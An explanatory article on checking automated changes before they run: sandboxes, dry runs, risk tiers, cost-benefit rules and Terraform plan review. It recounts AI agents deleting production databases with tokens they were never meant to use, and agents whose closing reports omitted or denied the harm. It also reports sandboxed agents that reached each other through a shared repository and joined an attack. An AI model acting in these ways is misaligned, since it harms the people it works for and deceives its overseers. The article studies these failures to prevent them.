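# Sandbox simulation and advance verification of high-risk automated changes

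## What it means to check a change before it runs

Sandbox simulation and advance verification are two ways to find out what a change to a computer system will do before it affects anything people depend on. Simulation runs the change where it can do no harm and records the result. Advance verification analyses the change without running it and tries to show that it cannot break a stated rule. Engineers have long used both on changes that people write. They now also need them for automated changes, which are changes to a system's configuration, code, data or permissions that software proposes or carries out. Many of these programs are now AI agents, in which a language model chooses which commands to run and acts on the results, often before anyone has read the commands.

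### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted it. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the following day. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the environment where a team tests changes before releasing them. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.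 PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave authority over everything else in the account, including production storage. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, did not require confirmation. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could then find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers stood at rental counters while the firms had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

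Crane said on Sunday that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of hearing of the problem, Mason Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and says the company keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, whatever the customer has configured. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab disputes what the token in this incident could do, but they disagree about Railway's tokens in general. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a token for one environment of one project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

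Some press versions include details that are not in Crane's post. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources" and bypassed a soft delete, which keeps deleted data recoverable for a while. Crane mentions no such command, and according to Abdelwahab, the API had no soft delete to bypass.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied with a long self-accusation, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presented this as a confession, but a language model generates such an answer from the conversation so far, like any other text, and has no log of whatever produced the earlier command. That explanation fits the facts and may be right, but the agent's answer isn't evidence for it. Agents' reports are unreliable even on the simpler question of what happened. Wang, Alam and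 colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and compared the agents' closing messages with the actual state of the files and databases. Gemini 3.5 Flash's message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's in 18 of 49. To find causes, the researchers ignored the agents' accounts and reran the sessions with one element changed.

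The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing a personal project's database on July 28, three months after PocketOS. The agent gave a planning tool the address of the production database when it should have given the address of a disposable test database, and the tool dropped all 22 tables. Such mistakes are common among publicly reported incidents. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The two largest causes were action on the wrong target (23) and high-impact action without the confirmation or limit a human process would require (21). The catalogue over-represents the kinds of incidents people choose to write about, so these figures are not failure rates for agents in general.

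### Basic terms

Production is the live system that real users and real data depend on. Staging is supposed to be separate from it, but sometimes only the name differs. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models routine jobs on servers that held both staging and production data. One product they tested was Valkey, a data store that divides a server into numbered databases. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put the production data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that ended in permanent loss, the loss came from a command that was meant to empty staging but emptied production instead. The researchers chose this layout, so the count shows how the accident happens but is little evidence of how often it does.

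The blast radius of a change is the set of services, data or users it could harm if it goes wrong. The PocketOS task concerned staging, but the token's blast radius was the whole account. Crane complained that the backups were "a copy in the same blast radius as the original".

Rollback means returning a system to its state before the change, and whether it is possible depends on the system as much as on the change. Apache Cassandra, a database that by default takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, permanently lost no protected data in 432 trials by Kaya and colleagues. MySQL and SQLite lost some in 15% of their trials. That gap overstates the danger to live data, because in more than half of the trials with losses, counted across all products, only a backup copy of one table was lost, and because the researchers had cleared the MySQL log that might otherwise have allowed a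 recovery.

The remaining terms name ways of looking ahead, and the PocketOS request is a convenient thing to try them on.

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. A dry run of the deletion would have printed the volume's identifier and, if the tool was well made, the environment the volume belonged to.

An emulator is software that stands in for a real service or device and returns the responses the real one should. An emulator of Railway's API would have reported a successful deletion without deleting anything. Unless somebody had loaded it with PocketOS's data, it would have returned the same response for a worthless volume as for the one that held the bookings.

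A digital twin is a model of a specific live system, kept up to date with that system's state. A twin of the PocketOS account would have included the link between this volume and the production database, so simulating the deletion would have brought down the simulated booking service.

Advance verification uses analysis or proof to check a change against a specification before the change runs. A specification is a precise statement of what must be true afterwards. Here it might be that no request arising from a staging task removes storage that a production service uses. Checking this takes one lookup of which services use the volume, but most useful specifications take much more work to check.

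All of these produce information, but stopping a change requires a gate, a point that the change cannot pass until a check succeeds or an authorised person approves. An instruction to the agent is not a gate, because the agent can disobey it. Crane wrote that PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's standing instructions already prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unasked, and the agent ran one anyway. Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the user's message, in sessions chosen because the models had already gone wrong in them. The share of sessions with harm fell from 85–98% to 67–80%.

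### Two meanings of "sandbox"

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a change can run without affecting production. People use sandboxes to contain harm and to predict effects, and a sandbox can succeed at either one while failing at the other. It contains harm if nothing inside it can reach anything outside. It predicts effects if the change has the same effects there as it would in production, which depends on fidelity, or how closely the sandbox matches production in the respects that matter to the change.

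A mock shell is a simple example of containing a command without predicting its effects. A shell is the program that takes typed commands, and a mock one only pretends to run them. This is safe, but it doesn't show where the path in a delete command leads after the system resolves every link and abbreviation, which is the most important thing to know about the command. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their agents a real shell inside a sealed container for the destructive tests. In one test, which contained a cleanup script that reached the user's home directory, GPT-5.6-luna caused the harm in all 30 repeated sessions. A mock shell that only recorded the command would have contained the harm in all 30 sessions without revealing it in any of them.

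The opposite failure is an accurate test whose effects are not contained. If the public report is right, this led to the best-known deletion of 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, in July. According to the report, the cause was a database shared between development work and the live site. In a reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, the agent fixes a bug and runs the project's tests to check the fix. The tests reliably show whether the code works, but they also recreate a table in the shared database, which wipes 1,206 production records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the same tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions.

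The tool in the July 2026 case has the same weakness by design. Will Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) explains how older versions of Prisma, a database toolkit, plan a change. To predict what the real database should look like, they replay the project's whole history of schema changes in a disposable "shadow" database. Each run begins by wiping the shadow database without a confirmation prompt, so the replay is harmless only if the address someone entered for it belongs to an isolated database. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a version that needs no shadow database, but the older documentation carries the same warning.

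A sandbox can also leak through services that nobody thought of as part of it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that it had meant to isolate from one another. The agents could all reach an internal package repository, a store of software components, and they found each other through it. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues, who retell the case, advise builders to keep shared services out of the sandbox because forbidding agents to message each other may not be enough. In their partial reconstruction of the case, 39 of the 50 agents with a motive to post did so despite such a rule.

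A sandbox needs two separate checks. To check containment, the designer lists everything that code inside the sandbox can reach, including credentials, network addresses and storage. To check how well the sandbox predicts production, the designer compares how the two behave. The PocketOS staging environment failed on containment because the agent could read a token that worked on production, and making the environment more like production would not have fixed that.

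### From proposal to undo

A change that goes through a full set of controls passes seven steps.

1. **Propose.** The software states the change it wants in a form that a person or another program can inspect, and does not yet have the power to carry it out.
2. **Classify.** A rule sorts the change by its blast radius and by whether rollback is possible. Low-risk changes can skip the next step.
3. **Check.** A dry run, a sandbox or advance verification examines the change. Two numbers describe how good a check is: its catch rate, the share of harmful changes that it stops, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless changes that it stops.
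4. **Decide.** The gate admits the change, refuses it, or escalates it, which means passing a decision that the automation may not take to a named person or role.
5. **Execute within a window.** The approved change may run for a limited period, the execution window, after which the approval lapses. The reason is drift: production keeps changing after the check, and the result of the check goes stale.
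6. **Watch.** Monitoring compares what happens with what the check predicted, and halts the change if the two part ways.
7. **Undo.** Rollback restores the earlier state.

At PocketOS the first and fifth steps happened at once, because the request that expressed the deletion also performed it. A token limited to the staging environment would have separated them, because Railway would have rejected the request. Classification would have been easy, since the command is called volumeDelete and a rule that holds every storage deletion would have caught it, whatever the agent was trying to do. A check would only have had to look up which environment the volume served. At the decision step, a person who had asked for a routine fix in staging and saw a request to delete a production volume would have refused it. Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself,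 and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so only approval by text message or email would work, and only if the agent cannot use that channel.

The fifth and sixth steps could have done little because the deletion took nine seconds, which is shorter than any practical window and too short for anyone to read an alert. The seventh could have made the incident minor. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, while the API erased them at once. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so the same delay on the API would have left more than 47 hours to reverse the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since added this delay.

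The recovery depended on copies the agent could not reach. Kaya and colleagues find the same in two other cases. In the Replit case, the platform's own rollback restored the data. In February 2026, an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for data specialists, along with its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that support staff at Amazon's cloud service held internally.

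## Deciding which changes need a check first

Checking a change takes time, and saves time only if the change would have caused harm. An organisation that rehearsed every edit an agent made would lose most of the speed it wanted from the agent, so some changes have to skip the check. The choice should depend on five properties of a change: whether anyone can undo it, how much it can affect, how different it is from earlier changes, how soon someone would notice any harm, and how much harm a delay would do.

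### Five criteria and their hard cases

Reversibility is hard to judge because undoing a change in the system does not always undo what followed from it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, gives scheduling meetings as an example of an action that is easy to reverse, in contrast to emailing outsiders. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on when a small AI model should hand a step to a larger one, puts moving a meeting in the same risk tier as emailing an outsider if the attendees get a notice. Both can be right, because the calendar entry can be restored in a second, but an attendee who has already changed a flight has to pay to change it again. IMDA's more general test is whether the change triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

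The blast radius of a command depends on its arguments as much as on the command itself. *Do I Need the Cloud?* therefore assigns a tier to the whole tool call, including its arguments, so deleting records with a narrow filter ranks below deleting them with no filter. The hard case is a change to something that many systems share. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe banks whose staff build their own agents on a common platform, including 20,000 employees at BNY. If the platform's credential template grants too much access, every agent built on it has the same fault, which a reviewer who examines the agents one at a time can easily miss.

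A thousand runs without trouble give a change a track record that a new change lacks, but that record covers only the conditions of those runs. Suppose a nightly cleanup job has worked for three years, and then an updated AI model starts choosing which files to delete. The command is the same, but the model introduces a new risk. Hsu and colleagues deal with this by treating evidence about an agent's reliability as void when its model, tools or credentials change in ways that could affect its behaviour.

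An undo is useful only if someone notices the harm in time. Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes would save a booking database, because customers would notice it missing the next morning, but not an archive that accountants open once a quarter. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, lets its agent close low-risk IT tickets without an engineer and has a reviewer audit a sample biweekly, because it considers every action in this group reversible. The group includes access requests, however, and if the agent grants access to the wrong person, revoking it at the next audit does not take back what that person has already copied.

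There may also be no time to simulate each decision before it takes effect. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a model that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds to stop fraud. The bank has to check the limits on the model's actions beforehand and use software to block anything outside them.

### Routine changes that carry high risk

Few of these properties are visible in the text of a change. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that labels orders either "active" or "cancelled". "Cancelled" covers both orders that customers cancelled and orders that the system closed for non-payment. The shop wants a third label, "expired", for the unpaid orders. In the code this looks like one new value and a few extra branches, and an agent can quickly make the change throughout the system.

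Adding a separate label for expired orders to a shop's software may change only a few lines of code, but it can cause problems elsewhere. A payment may succeed just after the order has expired, or refunds may already be in progress. Older versions of the software will receive a label they don't recognise. The existing records may not show which of the old cancellations were really expiries, so an agent that relabels them would be guessing. Some of these faults would show up only when someone compared monthly reports. A classifier that measured risk by the number of changed lines would let this change through without a check.

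Some edits are dangerous because they change what the agent is allowed to do next. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets agents edit files in a user's project folders without asking, but requires approval for writes anywhere else in the user's home directory. It does so because the home directory holds the agent's own configuration and the shell profile (a file of commands that run when a shell starts), and a small edit to either could loosen the agent's permissions.

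### When a check pays for itself

The criteria are used to compare expected losses. If a change has probability p of being harmful, and the loss would be L if it is, then running it without a check first has an expected loss of p × L.

A check costs C, including the delay it causes. If its catch rate is s, the harmful changes that slip through still cost p × (1 − s) × L on average. Let f be its false alarm rate and D the cost, in staff time and late delivery, of each good change it wrongly holds. Harmless changes are 1 − p of the total, so false alarms add (1 − p) × f × D. The check pays when

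p × L > C + p × (1 − s) × L + (1 − p) × f × D

and taking p × (1 − s) × L from both sides leaves

p × s × L > C + (1 − p) × f × D

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check. Running the check on changes with known outcomes gives estimates of s and f.

Suppose an agent wants to restructure a table in a production database. The change has a 1% chance (p) of causing a $500,000 loss (L). A check costs $50 (C) and catches 80% of harmful changes (s), but it also flags 10% of safe ones (f), and each false alarm costs $2,000 (D). The check prevents 0.01 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $4,000 of expected loss per change and has an expected cost of $50 + 0.99 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $248. The team should run the check, and this would hold even if the estimates were far off. False alarms account for $198 of the $248, so a more precise check would save more money than a faster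 one.

Suppose the costs are the same but the agent is editing an internal help page, with p at 0.1% and L at $5,000. The check prevents $4 in expected losses and costs $250, so the agent should make the edit without it. This would be true even if running the check were free, because false alarms would still cost about $200.

During an outage, simulating a fix first can cost more than it saves. Suppose the outage costs $10,000 a minute, and an agent proposes a fix with p at 10% because it wrote the fix in a hurry. With L at $500,000 and s at 0.8 as before, an eight-minute simulation prevents $40,000 of expected loss but adds $80,000 in downtime costs. Running the fix everywhere at once is cheaper than simulating it, but still leaves a one-in-ten chance of a $500,000 loss. It is better to take a smaller step that the team can reverse, such as trying the fix on one server in fifty and watching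 for a minute. If that trial exposes as many bad fixes as the simulation would, and ignoring false alarms, the expected costs are as follows.

| Option | Delay | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the fix everywhere now | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Simulate for eight minutes first | $80,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Try it on one server in fifty for a minute | $10,000 | $11,000 | $21,000 |

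Some fixes can't be divided up like this. A change to a shared database, for example, reaches all fifty servers at once. The team can then look for a different remedy that is easy to reverse. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, gives the example of a service that slows down after a release, where the agent can propose switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. A very fast check can also still be worthwhile, since a 30-second dry run costs $5,000 here and covers that cost if it catches more than a tenth of the harmful fixes.

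### What the rule leaves out

The hardest number to estimate is p. Instead of guessing it, a team can calculate the value of p at which the check breaks even, (C + f × D) ÷ (s × L + f × D), and then judge only whether the actual p is higher or lower. For the database change, the break-even value is $250 ÷ $400,200, or about 1 in 1,600. For the help page it is about 6%, and that judgment is easy.

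The database team would need a very long clean record to justify skipping the check. After n changes with no harm, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on p, the probability that a change causes harm, at about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. A thousand clean changes therefore show only that p is probably below 0.3%, which is still well above the threshold for skipping the check. To get down to that threshold, the team would need about 4,800 clean changes, all made under similar conditions.

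The agent's own estimate of the risk is a poor basis for deciding which changes need a check, because an agent that has misunderstood what a command does will probably misjudge its danger too. Bilal and colleagues want the probability of a violation to be measured over a stated range of incidents, with an independent judge deciding what counts as a violation.

Average loss is also a poor guide when a single loss would be fatal. Suppose a firm could not survive losing $10 million, and each change its agent makes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that loss. A check that costs $1,000 and catches 80% of these failures prevents an average loss of $800 per change, so under the rule the agent should skip it. After a thousand unchecked changes, the firm would have a 9.5% chance of having failed. Even with the check, the chance would be about 2%.

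*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls for a preventive boundary against irreversible harm. Either the agent must lack permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separately authorised path that no agent controls. The paper presents this as a theorem, though the argument is short. Monitoring detects the harm only after it has happened, and rollback cannot undo it.

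The rule also depends on whose losses go into L. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) retells the case of an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed, removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not put that customer back. L was close to zero for the user, while the gym and the other customer bore the loss and had no say in whether to check first.

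In response, ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advised people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks would not have helped here, because booking a gym class is already a very low-risk task. Approval might have helped if the agent had stated plainly in its request that someone else would lose a place. The gym could have prevented the problem more reliably, since a booking system should not let one customer's assistant remove another customer.

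### How existing schemes sort changes

IT service management, the discipline of running an organisation's computer services, has long sorted changes into three categories. A standard change is low-risk and well understood, follows a written procedure and is approved in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change must be made quickly, usually to end an outage or close a security hole, and whoever holds emergency authority gives it a shorter assessment.

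These categories fit the decision rule fairly well. The standard category amounts to doing the calculation once for a whole type of change, and the emergency category exists because delay makes up most of C. AI agents are harder to fit into the standard category because its advance approval is based on the written procedure, and an agent that chooses its own steps may reach the same result in a way nobody assessed. An organisation that wants to keep the advance approval should require the agent to follow the procedure. IMDA likewise rates an agent that uses its own judgement as riskier than one that follows set steps.

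US federal agencies choose their security measures from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Its control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, approve or reject each such change with security and privacy in mind, and keep records. CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse a change's security and privacy effects before making it. An optional addition to CM-3 requires the organisation to test a change before finalising it, and one to CM-4 requires the analysis to be done in a separate test environment. Work in that environment must not affect production, and production information must not accidentally enter it. NIST's August 2025 update did not change either control.

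How much of this applies depends on the system. The U.S. Department of Education's *Configuration Management Standards* (2025) apply CM-4 to systems of every impact level, but CM-3 only to those of moderate or high impact. Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes the catalogue, lists the separate test environment only for high-impact systems. The team behind a low-impact system must therefore assess a change beforehand but need not test it in a separate environment. Sorting changes by system is a reasonable first step, since L depends heavily on what the system does. It fails when a change begun in a minor system affects a major one, as at PocketOS, where the agent's task was in staging. CM-3 lets the organisation decide which changes to control, so a team can use the decision rule to choose them.

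The permission tiers that designers proposed for AI agents in 2026 are finer-grained, and they differ in what they classify. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant, classifies tools, so the assistant's internal tools run freely and everything else, including any file operation, needs the user's consent each time. *PegasusAI Studio* classifies by location, so edits inside the project need no consent. An agent that edits 200 project files in an afternoon would trigger 200 prompts under the first scheme and none under the second. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users who see too many prompts start to approve by reflex.

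*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's actions into tiers by how far their consequences can spread. Reading is the lowest tier, followed by editing and testing inside a sandbox. The top tier covers network access, credentials, deployment, publishing software and destructive file operations, and always requires a person's approval. This requirement would have stopped the PocketOS agent when it tried to use the credential, before the deletion.

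Dayos sorts tickets by type and scores each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes. These categories overlap, because the agent may grant access requests alone, and granting access is a permission change. IMDA's account includes the $121,000 a year that Dayos saved in licence fees, but not the number of tickets the agent got wrong.

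Of these approaches, the tiers in *Do I Need the Cloud?* come closest to the decision rule because they account for each call's arguments, which L depends on. But the paper uses the tiers to label research data and does not offer them as a security standard. There is little direct evidence that any of these schemes prevents harm. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations, which are the ones that need the tiers.

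### Actions that no sandbox can rehearse

A team can test a database change on a copy because the copy behaves like the database. A sandbox cannot fully test a payment or a message to an outsider, because the effect depends on a bank, supplier or customer outside the sandbox. An emulator of a payment service can confirm that a request has the right format, account and amount, but it cannot show that the supplier already has a cheque for the same invoice. Similarly, a test message sent within the sandbox cannot show that a customer will read a blunt reminder as the end of the contract.

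Most of these actions are also hard or impossible to undo. Hsu and colleagues grade messages to outsiders as hard to reverse, and fund transfers and regulatory filings as irreversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a design for safer agents that takes a snapshot before every destructive action so that the agent's own system can be restored. The paper acknowledges that a snapshot cannot recall an email, and its design requires human approval for irreversible actions outside the system.

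The most useful step is to separate preparation from sending. The agent can work out the amount, look up the recipient and write the text in a sandbox, where mistakes do no harm, so that only sending needs approval. The approver should see the actual recipient and amount. Hsu and colleagues point out that an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval is riskier than a fully autonomous agent that can only read, because that click may be the only check before a wrong draft loses money.

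Some of these actions become partly reversible if there is a delay before they are final. For medium-risk actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user and allowing about 30 seconds to cancel. That helps only if someone is watching, so an agent that sends invoices at night would need to hold them until morning.

For payments, the usual control is a limit above which a person must approve, and the decision rule can be used to set it. Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong and the money cannot be recovered. A clerk's review costs $5, catches 90% of the wrong payments and delays 1% of the good ones at a cost of $20 each. Review is worth its cost when 0.001 × 0.9 × L exceeds $5.20, where L is the payment amount, so the limit should be about $5,800. Because an agent could still make ten payments of $5,000 without reaching that limit, the bank or payment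 service should also enforce a limit on the daily total.

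## Previewing a change with a dry run

A dry run is usually the easiest check, because it takes seconds or minutes and needs no copy of the system. Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, has a built-in dry run. Terraform creates cloud infrastructure, such as servers, networks and databases, from a written description. When an engineer or an agent edits the description, Terraform works out which requests to send to the cloud provider to make the real system match it.

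### How Terraform plans a change

Terraform keeps a record, called the state, that links each item in the description to a real object. In an example from *Terraform apply when external change happens* (2021), the state links the name aws_vpc.my_vpc to a private network whose identifier at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is vpc-12345. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how planning works from there:

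1. Terraform asks the provider for the current settings of every object in the state and updates its record.
2. It compares these settings with the description.
3. It lists the actions that would make the two match. An action can create an object, update it, delete it or replace it. Replacing means deleting the object and creating a new one, which is necessary when a setting cannot change on an existing object.
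4. If the user asks for it, Terraform saves the list to a file.
5. When the user later applies that file, Terraform carries out the actions in it and no others.

The plan runs the provider's read requests and Terraform's planning code. It skips every request that would change something, so an agent can produce a plan with read-only credentials.

Approval has to come between steps 4 and 5, because Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, as HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* points out. Without a saved file, Terraform makes a fresh plan and asks for approval, unless an option disables the prompt. A pipeline that uses this option may run a plan nobody has seen, even if someone reviewed an earlier one. The saved file also needs protection, because it holds passwords in readable form and an agent that can overwrite it could swap in a different plan after the approval.

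### An edit that deletes a database

A user of HashiCorp's forum wanted to encrypt an existing database at AWS and added one line to its description, storage_encrypted = true. As the user reports in *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, Terraform then planned to destroy the database. AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance* gives the reason: AWS can encrypt such a database only when creating it. Terraform would have deleted the old database and created an empty, encrypted one. The relevant part of the preview would look like this:

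```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "postgres" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol -/+ means "destroy and then create", and the comment shows which setting causes this. Someone who reviewed only the edited line would not see the symbol or the comment. The totals at the bottom are a weaker warning, because replacing a randomly generated name in HashiCorp's tutorial produces the same totals.

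Two settings in the description protected this database. The first, prevent_destroy, makes Terraform stop with an error when a plan would destroy the object, and it stopped the user here. The second, AWS's own deletion protection, would have made AWS reject the request. Without them, the loss could have been permanent, because the description also set AWS to skip the final backup.

An agent might easily have removed the first protection, prevent_destroy, because Terraform's error message lists disabling it as one way to continue, and the setting is in the same block that the agent was already editing.

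### Why Terraform refuses a stale plan

Each time Terraform changes the state, it saves a new snapshot with a lineage and a serial. The lineage is an identifier that stays the same across the series of snapshots, and the serial is a number that increases with each new one. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that a saved plan contains the lineage and serial of the snapshot it started from. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares both with those of the latest snapshot.

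Suppose an agent saves a plan at serial 41, and a colleague's run then changes a network and produces serial 42. Terraform rejects the agent's plan as stale because it may depend on a network that no longer exists. If the lineage differs, the plan belongs to another series of snapshots, and Terraform rejects it with a different error. A run that changes nothing produces no new snapshot, so it should leave earlier plans valid. However, Kansberry got the stale-plan error after such a run, and no one in the thread explains why.

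The comparison is crude because any change to the state invalidates every waiting plan, even those unrelated to the change. If other runs change the state at random about every 20 minutes and approval takes 30 minutes, 22% of plans will still be valid by then. If approval takes five minutes, 78% will still be valid. HashiCorp recommends splitting a very large description into smaller ones that a team can apply separately, which also reduces the number of unrelated changes to each state.

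The comparison also misses some important changes, because the serial increases only when Terraform saves a snapshot. Applying a saved plan skips the fresh read of the infrastructure, so Terraform cannot detect manual changes made since the plan.

| What happens after the plan | What Terraform does on applying it |
|---|---|
| Another Terraform run changes the state | Refuses the plan |
| Someone changes a setting by hand that the plan also changes | Overwrites the manual change |
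| Someone changes a setting by hand that the plan leaves alone | Leaves the manual change in place |
| Someone adds an object that Terraform does not manage | Ignores the object |

*Terraform apply when external change happens* tests the second row. The author saved a plan to resize a server to "medium", resized it to "small" by hand, and then applied the plan. Terraform changed the server to medium without a warning. In production, this could undo a change that an engineer had made an hour earlier to end an outage. A team can reduce the risk from this form of drift by making a new plan just before execution and comparing it with the approved one.

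### What the preview leaves out

HashiCorp's design document *Resource instance change lifecycle* describes a Terraform plan as a prediction of the "approximate effect" of a change. Some values, such as a new server's address, do not exist until the provider creates the object, and the plan shows them as "known after apply". If a value is known in the plan, the result must match it or Terraform reports an error, though plugins built on older code are exempt from some of these errors. An unknown value can be anything of the right type. For example, if a firewall rule admits traffic from a new server, a reviewer can see that the rule will admit some address, but not which one.

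A plan can also give reviewers false alarms by listing changes that never happen. In an example from HashiCorp, the plan lists two updates but Terraform makes only one. The second object took a value from a lookup that Terraform had to repeat during execution. The plan listed an update because the lookup might have returned a new value, but it returned the old one.

An ordinary Terraform plan can miss changes made outside Terraform, ending with "No changes" even when someone has opened a firewall. Khan's *Discrepancy in terraform remote state file (S3)* describes a firewall rule, added by another program, that appeared only in a special plan that lists outside changes. Even that plan covers only what Terraform manages. HashiCorp's *Detecting and managing drift with Terraform* gives the example of software installed on a server, which Terraform cannot detect. If a colleague adds a subnet by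 hand and an agent then plans to delete the network around it, the preview will not show the subnet, and AWS will reject the deletion because the network is still in use.

Such rejections come only when Terraform makes the real request. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), which classifies errors in Terraform code written by language models, lists conflicts with existing infrastructure and missing dependencies among the causes. Timing can also cause a failure. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* describes cases where Terraform cannot find an object it has just created, often because the provider's records are not yet up to date.

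### How often valid code fails to deploy

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often code that looks valid fails to deploy. They gave six language models 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services. Their system, IaCGen, checked the format of each template, ran a syntax checker and then deployed the template in a real AWS account kept for testing. Of the templates that passed the syntax check, 42.7% failed to deploy. On the first attempt, the models produced a deployable template for 20.8% to 30.2% of the tasks.

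The same gap appeared in the templates the researchers collected from AWS's samples and public code repositories to build the test. The syntax checker passed 465 of them, but deployment testing eliminated 57%, leaving 200.

These figures do not measure how often a change fails after a clean Terraform plan. The researchers used CloudFormation, AWS's equivalent of Terraform, and their syntax checker does not contact AWS, while a Terraform plan does. The most common error, at about 15%, was a parameter with no value, which a Terraform plan would normally detect. The test account was also empty, so a template that needed an existing network failed there but might have worked in a company's account. A plan would still not detect many of the other failures, which can be found only by deploying to a test account or an emulator.

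The models in this test, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones still make mistakes that a basic check can find. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 wrote configurations that failed Terraform's validation command, which runs before planning. Most of these failures came from references to resources the models had never declared.

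When IaCGen returned error messages to the model, Claude 3.5's deployment success rate rose from 30.2% on the first attempt to 91.6% within ten attempts. But a template that deploys may still be wrong. In a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the models' final templates had all the resources and settings that an expert had listed as necessary.

A failed deployment can also do damage, because Terraform has no built-in rollback and may stop halfway. In the database example, Terraform deletes the old database before requesting the new one. If AWS then rejects the request, perhaps because the chosen machine type does not support encryption, the team is left with no database. The preview does not show whether AWS will reject the request.

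### Automatic rules on the plan

Terraform can export a saved plan as structured data, so a program can check it against fixed rules. To enforce the rule "no deletion of storage tagged production", the program checks each planned change to a database or disk and rejects the plan if the change's actions include "delete" and the resource is tagged "production". It has to search the whole list of actions, because a replacement contains both "delete" and "create". It also has to read the tags from before the change, since an agent could remove the tag in the same edit.

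Even then, the rule would not have protected the forum user's database, which had no tags in its description. A safer rule blocks the deletion of any storage not tagged as disposable, and requires a person's approval to add that tag.

Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial for a free rule-checking tool, shows how to score the whole plan instead. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. For a group of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, creation adds 10 points and deletion adds 100. The tool automatically approves a plan that scores below 30 and does not change permissions. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while one that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

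The tutorial's rules would be dangerous in production without changes. They assign no score to databases, so a plan that deletes one scores 0 and passes. The permissions rule checks for resources whose type is exactly "aws_iam", but real types have longer names, such as "aws_iam_role", so the rule never matches anything. A team should test each rule on a plan that the rule should reject.

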